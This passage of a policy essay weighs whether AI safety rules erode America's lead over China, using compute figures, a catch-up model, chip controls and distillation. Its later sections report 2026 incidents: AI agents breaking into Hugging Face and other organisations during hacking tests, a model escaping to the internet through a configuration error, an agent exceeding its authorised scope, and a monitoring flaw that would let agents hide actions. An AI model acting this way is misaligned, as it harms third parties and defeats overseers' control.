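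China's chips are also spread more thinly than national totals show. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that the United States has three leading developers and China has dozens of strong ones. He means this as a Chinese strength, but training a very capable model is easier with many chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest site. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in August 2024 had the power of 80,000 H100s, so by this measure Horinger is 27 months behind. Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028, a level that American sites passed between September 2024 and February 2025, so the gap would then be more than three years.

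### The lead in capability

Capability is harder to measure than chips because it has no natural unit. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this lag is a rough guide to China's position, but it leaves out any better model that a Chinese company keeps closed.

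The 8-point gap is larger than a four-month lag would suggest. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, but the lag in months grows only as time passes.

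Percentages are a worse measure of the lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 percent. That figure comes from ratings on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 points there and the top Chinese one 1,464, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). But the zero point of these ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how the models compare. On the usual scale for these ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

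Other percentage estimates of the gap depend heavily on which tests they include. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put China's shortfall at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. DeepSeek scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 46 and 79 percent on abstract puzzles that the developers had not been able to study in advance.

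CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were not public. However, CAISI is an American government body judging a Chinese product, and its figure is an estimate from a trend line.

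The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, diverge in the same way. It nearly matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the price, according to the Bloomberg Businessweek survey in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But when CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested its offensive hacking, it fell far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The British institute estimates the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

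Most recent estimates of the overall lag are between three and nine months. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Congressman Khanna (2026) put it at "potentially only 3-6 months". 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited an Epoch AI figure of six to seven months for the gap between the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and reported that the gap might widen to nine. Sacks's estimate of "six to nine months" was therefore fair, even if one disagrees with the conclusion he drew from it.

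| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips have gone since 2022 (Epoch AI) | US 72%, China 10%: about 7 to 1 | Chinese use of chips in other countries |
| Who owned AI chips at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Over 70% and just over 5%: about 14 to 1 | Smuggled chips, rented capacity, other American owners |
| Capability index, Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average since 2023 | Unreleased models; recent changes, which the average smooths out |
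| Capability index, open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average in 2026 | Closed Chinese models, unreleased models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on 16 tests or fewer (CAISI) | 8 months in April 2026 | Unreleased models, later Chinese releases |
| GLM 5.3 against Opus 5.5 (Ahmed) | 6 to 7 months in November 2026 | Unreleased models |
| Arena ratings (Caixin Global) | 2.7% in March 2026 | Anything that casual users don't notice |

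These capability figures exclude models that companies have built but not released. If American developers hold back their best models for longer than Chinese developers do, the true lead is larger than the table shows. The omission matters most in a race towards recursive self-improvement, because a developer's own researchers can use a model for months before releasing it.

### Why sixteen times the compute is worth only half a year

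The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to reconcile the two leads. Heffernan reports that IFP found a sixteenfold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months on the Epoch index. The actual lead is about six and a half months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Alexander had allowed for such copying in principle, writing that most advances in either country soon spread to the other or get stolen, but he applied this to clever methods and still expected the compute advantage to carry over to the models.

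IFP's figure implies that tenfold compute is worth about 11 months before copying, close to the lower end of Alexander's range. So his conversion was reasonable, but the one-to-two-year lead it produced was roughly two to four times the real one. Rules that add 2 percent to training costs would cause the three to six days of delay calculated above, which is 2 to 3 percent of a lead of six and a half months. A package that adds 10 percent to training costs would use up 7 to 15 percent of the lead, and ten such packages would use up most or all of it.

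That assumes that each day of delay costs a day of lead, whereas diffusion should make the loss smaller.

### How long the leader could stop

In his September essay calling for slower development, Amodei wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have. He thought Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than that. By contrast, the economist Li Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a leader can stop for longer than its lead, because the follower loses its source of help as it catches up.

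Let *G* be the gap in capability. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of it each month, *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, δ. Once the leader has halted, the gap shrinks at the rate

*a* + δ*G*.

Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

(*G*₀ + *a*/δ)*e*^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

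The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 4, the follower gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

The lead in months is shorter than the catch-up time. A follower that has been keeping pace with the leader moves at *a* + δ*G*₀, so at that speed it would cover the gap in *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which is greater than one if there is any diffusion.

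In Gan's main case, the leader is six months ahead and the follower needs twelve months to catch up. That requires *u* to be about 3.9, with diffusion closing about 13 percent of the gap each month. If the gap starts at 100 units, the follower's progress looks like this.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Closed per month by own research | Closed per month by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
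| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

After six months, the length of the original lead, the follower still has almost a third of the distance to go and is progressing at less than half its original speed.

Gan's twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. He took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose numbers are judgments made for a scenario, and calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for the two to be consistent. With the same catch-up time, that share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the true share. For a lead of six and a half months, the catch-up time would be 13 months if diffusion supplied 80 percent of China's progress, nine months if it supplied half,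 and six and a half months if it supplied none.

The scenario also starts in the future, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and compute doubles every six months from then on. Gan's full model lets research speed up as compute and capability grow, which makes the follower's own compute more important. In his main case, the follower's research is worth only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, but China has more compute than that. In a variant where the figure is about 7 percent, close to the sixteen-to-one ratio, the catch-up time falls from twelve months to 9.1. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, so stopping would be more dangerous than the size of the lead suggests. This supports Alexander's view that the argument will change if China solves its chip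 shortage.

A halt that lasts for the whole catch-up time leaves the leader with nothing in reserve. A government that wants to keep three months in reserve could halt for nine months in the main case, or for about six if the follower has 7 percent of the compute. The right size for the reserve depends on what the government fears, so the model can't be used to set it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that none of them had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better, which would mean that no lead is ever large enough to absorb a delay.

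### When a slowed leader loses its place

Most safety rules slow a developer without stopping it. Suppose the leader moves at a steady speed *v*. The gap then settles towards

(*v* − *a*)/δ.

If *v* is at least as large as *a*, this is never negative, so the follower never overtakes. If *v* is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. The leader therefore has to advance at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, but it doesn't have to match the follower's current speed, most of which comes from copying.

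With the numbers in the table, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its full speed and stay ahead. Gan's fuller model gives a similar result in terms of compute. At full speed the leader uses half its compute to make models more capable, and it could cut that share to 0.86 percent without being overtaken. If it cuts the share to 0.5 percent and puts more compute into safety research, the follower passes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the follower in this scenario has very little research capacity. Where research is equally productive on both sides, the leader needs to use about as much compute for it as the follower does. Against a rival with a sixteenth of its compute, that would be about 3 percent of the leader's compute.

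Keeping first place is a weak test, however, because a slower leader has a smaller lead and so less time to react if something goes wrong. At half speed it would never lose first place, but the time needed to catch up with it would eventually fall from twelve months to under seven.

By the same formula, a rule that makes the leader permanently 2 percent slower shortens the catch-up time by about five days, after which it stays constant. A permanent 10 percent slowdown shortens it by about 24 days. Without diffusion, the losses would keep adding up, and a 2 percent slowdown would reduce the lead by a week every year. A single delay does less lasting damage in the model. If the leader halts for a month and then returns to full speed, it regains half of the lost ground in about five months, because a follower that has moved closer has less to copy.

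These results depend on constant speeds, and Krishnan could fairly reply that he is worried about rules that slow development by much more than 2 percent. By Gan's threshold, though, a rule would eliminate America's lead entirely only if it slowed American progress to the rate at which China could advance with no American work to copy.

### Chip exports

Alexander thinks anyone worried about China should worry about chips first. He cites IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would be ten. If Washington also let Nvidia sell China its more advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about two, and in the most permissive scenario China would add more than the United States.

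At Alexander's conversion rate, a drop in America's compute advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten its lead by eight to seventeen months, about eighty times the delay from a 2 percent safety burden. That comparison exaggerates somewhat, because the projections cover only one year's new chips and a country's position depends on all the chips it has. Gan's formula gives a smaller effect. If China's compute rose from a tenth of America's to half, and research speed grows with the square root of compute as Gan assumes, the catch-up time in the main case would fall from twelve months to between seven and eight, and the gap itself would start to narrow. Even so, the export decision would shorten the lead by roughly thirty times as much as the 2 percent slowdown.

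American policy has changed direction since Alexander wrote. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20 it had sold there before, according to Epoch AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By November the pressure was for tighter controls, and Ahmed described stricter rules on renting chips and a crackdown on distillation. Sales on the scale of IFP's twofold scenario have probably not happened, because they would be hard to reconcile with a ratio of sixteen to one late in the year.

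Chips have certainly been smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, removing them would slow its own research by about 18 percent on Gan's assumption and add a little over a month to the catch-up time in his main case. That is about eight times as much time as the 2 percent slowdown would take away. If a safety rule delayed the United States by a week and customs officers caught the smugglers, the United States would be further ahead than if neither had happened.

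One objection to the controls is that they push China to build its own chips. The Institute for Progress replies that China would protect Huawei's market whatever Washington sold, and that Huawei can't produce enough anyway, because other controls deny China the machines for making chips. Epoch AI's forecasts support the second point. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's software is also less reliable, which is why Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

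Some Chinese companies dispute this. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If true, it would mean that China can train large models without Nvidia, but not that it has enough chips to match what American companies train.

### Whether China is content to follow

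Alexander's confidence also depends on his view that China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy. He says that China isn't interested in competing on models because its leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. Krishnan calls this "an awfully load bearing claim" and finds it a little too convenient. He argues that China's official statements don't always describe what it is working on, and that its position in electric cars, solar panels and 5G suggests that it does more than follow.

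The claim that China isn't competing on models is less plausible now than when it was made. In 2026 the developer Zhipu took first place in a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes software with little supervision, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 a few weeks later. China trails by about half a year, and a country content with a gap of one or two years would not have stayed that close. Alexander could answer that a good fast follower stays as close as it can without spending heavily, and that no Chinese model has yet led the Epoch index. Either way, the lead he was relying on is smaller than he thought.

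It is harder to tell what Beijing believes about superintelligence. Spending is one clue, since a government that expected the first superintelligence to settle everything would presumably spend heavily to get it. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would invest roughly $764 billion in 2026, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Both totals were growing at about 80 percent a year, so China was not making a special effort to close the gap. Its companies may be unable to close it. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Alexander himself notes that the state would have to lead any build-out on the American scale. In January, Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of catching up, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations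 in Global AI Race* (2026).

Chinese developers also give away most of their best models, which is normal for companies that are behind, have few paying customers and want people to use their work. Giving models away would be strange for a company that thought it was close to a decisive secret, but it is weak evidence of what these developers expect in the long run.

Krishnan makes a stronger point when he calls Chinese scepticism "an unstable parameter", because beliefs can change. If Beijing changed its mind in 2027, it could find the money within months and order more spying and distillation almost at once, but it could not quickly get the chips. Huawei's limits on memory and manufacturing would remain for several years, and most of the extra money would go to buying chips that American law forbids Nvidia to sell. So for the rest of this decade, a change of belief in Beijing would matter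 less than a change of export policy in Washington. Alexander expects that to end around 2035, when he thinks China could compete seriously on compute and might then pull ahead because of its factories and cheap energy.

Krishnan also says that the real contest is over applications. He thinks Chinese products are worse than the models inside them, but the evidence from usage is mixed. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. Businesses are more sensitive to price, and Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. For its survey, Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000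 by switching to a Chinese model for most of its work, according to the same article in El Financiero. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem, so an American model released a week earlier would not have kept him as a customer.

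## How a safety rule could strengthen the side that adopts it

A safety rule that delays the United States by a few days can still leave it further ahead if the rule delays China more or spares American developers a longer delay later. Alexander thinks this might happen in four ways, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds a fifth, that people adopt AI sooner when they can trust it.

### Security against theft and copying

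Alexander's first example is that measures to contain AI systems also keep out spies. He calls SB 53, which includes a reporting duty on model weights, the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. When he wrote, he thought the safety movement was more interested in such measures than any other political group.

A security rule would not have to achieve much to pay for itself. Once the gap between leader and follower has settled in Gan's model, the catch-up time is

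ln(*v*/*a*) / δ,

where *v* is the leader's speed, *a* the follower's own research and δ the rate of copying. In his main case, a rule that slows the leader by 2 percent would win back the five days it costs if it also cut copying by 1.3 percent. A 10 percent slowdown would need a cut of about 7 percent. If copying supplies half of the follower's progress instead of four-fifths, the required cuts are 3 and 15 percent.

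Krishnan doubts that there is much theft to prevent. He writes in Strange Loop Canon that model weights are worth billions of dollars and that the laboratories protect them accordingly. He would accept stronger protection, but thinks it would help against China only if Chinese progress came from espionage or stolen weights, which "definitely does not seem to be the case".

The public record on break-ins mostly supports him. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets while Ding worked for Chinese firms, but the secrets concerned Google's AI chips and data centres. Nobody has publicly shown that a leading Chinese model was built from stolen weights, although a successful theft might stay secret.

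There is much more evidence of distillation, which requires customer accounts rather than spies. OpenAI complained about it to a House committee on 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

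Anthropic's distillation figures are claims about its own competitors, and outsiders can't check them. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* makes that point about the company's earlier figures. It adds that a narrowing gap between US and Chinese models does not prove that distillation narrowed it, since Chinese engineers have made advances of their own.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, are less cautious. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese developers' strategy and says it significantly shortens their development times. But some of the supporting detail can't be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out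 in August 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1's release.

Some AI researchers think distillation matters less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the exchanges disclosed in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which is enough to improve the later stages of a model's training. But it argues that distillation is probably not crucial, because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and another model's answers can't replace that practice. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that frontier models' answers give a new reasoning model a good start, but argues that Chinese laboratories would not suffer greatly without them.

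However, Interconnects was judging the February figures. At its rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's later campaign would have yielded 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about nine times as many as the February figures imply. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes papers from 2024 to 2026 in which Chinese researchers explain how to distil a leading model's reasoning, in some cases with methods for avoiding detection. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects that accusations against three laboratories have turned into a claim about the whole country. That objection was fair in February, but Anthropic has since accused seven laboratories.

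Indirect evidence also suggests that copying of some kind matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with little compute are unlikely to discover new methods faster than those with more, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods. If so, Chinese developers could hardly stay half a year behind on a small fraction of America's compute without learning a good deal from American work. Some of that learning comes from published papers, and security rules would not stop that part.

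On October 12, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning data that distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the agencies are right about distillation's importance, Chinese models should now fall further behind. Ahmed reported in November that the gap might widen to nine months, which fits that prediction, but tighter chip controls would also widen it. Distillers can also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, which Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as much harder to prevent.

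Krishnan therefore seems right about stolen weights, but he probably underestimates how much Chinese developers take from American models. That doesn't help Alexander's example much, because SB 53 deals with protecting weights, and distillation doesn't require access to them. Anthropic also built its October safeguards though no law required them.

The case for a legal duty is stronger because a company that shuts distillers out bears the lost revenue alone, while every American developer benefits if China falls behind. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Distillers shut out by one company can also move to another. A rule that made all American developers verify their customers would deal with both problems, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE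 Act contains one.

A compulsory wait before release could help the leader by delaying the follower's copying, though that may not be its purpose. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. During a 30-day wait, the leader's researchers could use a new model before the follower could copy it. The leader would lose a month of sales, but part of the follower's progress would also be delayed. A rule designed around customer checks and release could therefore plausibly lengthen the American lead. The security duties in present laws probably add little to what companies already do.

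### Chip location checks

Safety advocates would value location checks mainly as a way to monitor an international pause, if governments ever agreed on one, with less smuggling as a side benefit.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Guangzhou is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. If the response arrives within five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A slow response is less informative, because the network may be busy.

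The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. It can't find older chips that lack the feature, and it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the server. Officials would then know that the chip was missing and who had bought it, but someone would still have to investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office responsible for stopping smuggling, has a chip-control budget of about $50 million a year, according to Astral Codex Ten, which experts consider too little.

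Even partly effective location checks would gain more time than a mild safety law would lose. Removing all smuggled chips would add a little over a month to the catch-up time in Gan's main case, as calculated above. If location checks eventually removed half of them, the gain would be about 17 days, more than three times the loss from a 2 percent slowdown. The gain would come gradually, as the smuggled chips already in China wore out.

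An opponent of safety rules can accept all this and still oppose every other rule on the safety movement's list. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act of 2025 proposed location checks as an export control, with no testing or disclosure duties for AI developers. Alexander replies with a point about political support, citing a Washington Examiner article that credits effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, with some of the strongest bills to preserve American AI supremacy. That may be a reason for China hawks to want safety advocates as allies, but it doesn't make a testing rule any better for the American lead. Location checks work by a sound mechanism and could be useful, though they are unproven against determined smugglers.

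### American restraint and China's own rules

Alexander hopes that American restraint would help cautious people in China, because people there are debating whether the country can pursue safety without losing to America. He points to the TIME article "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the US". If Washington dismisses safety as a handicap, opponents of caution in China can say that their country would be foolish to accept one.

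China already regulates AI more than the United States does at the federal level, mostly to control content and protect users. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The output must also respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Rules on chatbots that behave like human companions followed on 15 July 2026. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) shows that the chatbot rules affected some of the country's largest developers.

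These rules do little about the dangers that SB 53 addresses. The 2023 measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could develop a very dangerous model internally without breaking them. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses loss of control over AI but has no legal force.

The Chinese rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own AI companies, but they are no evidence that American restraint encourages it to do so. China introduced them when the United States had no general federal AI law to imitate, and did so for its own reasons, including censorship.

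Some American measures could also discourage the people Alexander wants to help. China rejected the accusations about distillation and promised "countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext to contain its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing may see chip tracking and blocked accounts as more containment, even if their American supporters describe them as safety measures. A rule that protects the American lead can weaken the message that both countries should be careful. The argument from example is plausible, but almost no direct evidence supports it. If setting an example does work, the main benefit would be a lower risk of catastrophe, and the American lead might not change.

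### Reliability and adoption

Mowshowitz argues that a complete lack of regulation would slow the use of AI, because people won't use systems they can't trust to do important economic or military work. He thinks American companies spend too little on reliability even for their own commercial purposes. Krishnan partly agrees. "Cars with seatbelts beat cars without seatbelts," he writes, and he regards much safety work as ordinary engineering that any widely used product needs.

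Companies already have a reason to build reliable systems if customers want them, but a safety rule can help when customers can't tell which systems are reliable. A hospital can't inspect a model's training or watch what happens to the data it sends. An independent audit would let a careful developer prove its claims, and the hospital might buy sooner.

A trustworthy outside audit of this kind would have greatly helped customers of two Chinese developers, if Anthropic's account of recent events is accurate. Anthropic, which has an interest in publicising these events, says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, while its customers believed that Moonshot's own Kimi model had answered them. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance data on one person. Anthropic says DeepSeek also forwarded requests that exposed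 working passwords for a Russian government database.

But that example is about confidentiality, and the American safety laws mostly deal with other things. A hospital can't learn whether a model gets drug doses right from a test of whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Duties that relate more closely to customers' concerns tend to fall on the businesses that use AI, where compliance is most expensive. The GDPR's drafters also hoped that trust would help the digital economy grow, but the studies described earlier found fewer new apps and less investment. The start-ups that switched to cheap Chinese models also did so without waiting for better safety tests.

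The argument is stronger for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A bank would worry about that fault as much as a safety regulator would. A rule requiring tests of whether agents stay within their limits could speed up adoption, but nobody has yet measured adoption before and after such a rule.

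### Preventing a longer stoppage

Alexander also sees safety rules as insurance against the overreaction he expects after an AI disaster, even a small one. A rule that makes such a disaster less likely might save more time than it takes.

Let *d* be the delay that the rule causes, *D* the length of the stoppage after an accident, and *q* the amount by which the rule lowers the chance of that accident. On average the rule saves time if

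*qD* > *d*.

Alexander's example is a rule that adds 1 percent to training costs and halves the chance of a near-term catastrophe. By the earlier conversion, the rule would cause a delay of 1.6 to 3.2 days. If it lowered the chance from 10 to 5 percent, the stoppage would have to last longer than 32 to 64 days for the rule to save time. A three-month moratorium would be long enough, but a two-week pause would not. This calculation leaves out the harm from the catastrophe itself, and preventing that harm is the main reason for the rule.

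Events in 2026 give some idea of how long such stoppages last. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests since April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

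Both companies then suspended part of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes its August pause, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the second pause as 11 days, apparently counting from the incident on 20 September. OpenAI may have extended the pause to its other models a few days after the incident.

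| Company | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | August; announced on the 18th | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Start date unclear |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Summer; disclosed on 31 August | Several weeks for the training environments |
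| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Up to 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; reported shelved on 28 September | Open-ended when reported |

OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to at most 25 days. A rule that prevented half of that would have saved the company about 12 days, while a 2 percent burden would delay it by three to six days. This comparison overstates the rule's benefit, because OpenAI kept working on other things during the pauses and lost less than 25 days of progress.

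OpenAI's American competitors gained ground while it was dealing with these problems. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) reports that on 7 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an Anthropic model shared first place on an index of test scores, with 53 points. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it scored 58. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September. There is no clear sign that Chinese developers gained, since the six-to-seven-month gap that Ahmed reported in November is within the range of estimates from before the pauses.

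These dates can't show that the pauses caused OpenAI to fall behind. Opus 5.5 came out two days after the September incident, so Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on it beforehand, partly during months when it had suspended some of its own training. The comparison with China is even less informative, because estimates of China's lag differ by several months and a loss of 11 days would be too small to detect. No one can observe how far OpenAI would have got without the pauses, or how many accidents it would have had under stricter rules.

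The political reaction was milder than Alexander had feared. He thought a small accident might cause a panic, for example if an AI inserted malware into code and brought down a few websites. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) that almost 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Yet the Senate's talks on a federal law stalled, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary.

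Investigations did follow. Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley opened one in September. At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Investigations take up lawyers' and managers' time, but neither of these is known to have stopped a training run. An accident with many deaths might produce the reaction Alexander expects. So far, the companies have imposed the known stoppages on themselves, and those of known length were shorter than his example requires.

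Existing laws did not prevent the accidents. SB 53 had been in force since January 2026, but it lets developers decide much of what goes into their safety policies and does not specify how to isolate a model during a test. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The security duties in the EU's code mostly concern intruders, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already inside OpenAI's systems.

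Rules that require more testing could cause accidents. The July attack and Anthropic's three breaches all happened during tests of hacking ability, and both state laws require developers to evaluate whether their models could hack critical infrastructure. The large developers would run such tests anyway, so the laws probably add few new ones. But a legislature that wants more testing should also require developers to contain the models they test.

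Compulsory outside audits, which the Frontier Act proposes, might have done more. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, according to The Straits Times. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. An auditor might still have missed the weaknesses behind the July attack.

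A rule that only prohibited internet access might not have prevented the September escape either, since the model got out through a configuration error. Before OpenAI resumed training, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. A rule could require developers to do this before starting a large training run. OpenAI did it under pressure, while training was suspended, but a developer that did it while preparing the run might not have to stop training.

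## How competitors change the risks they take

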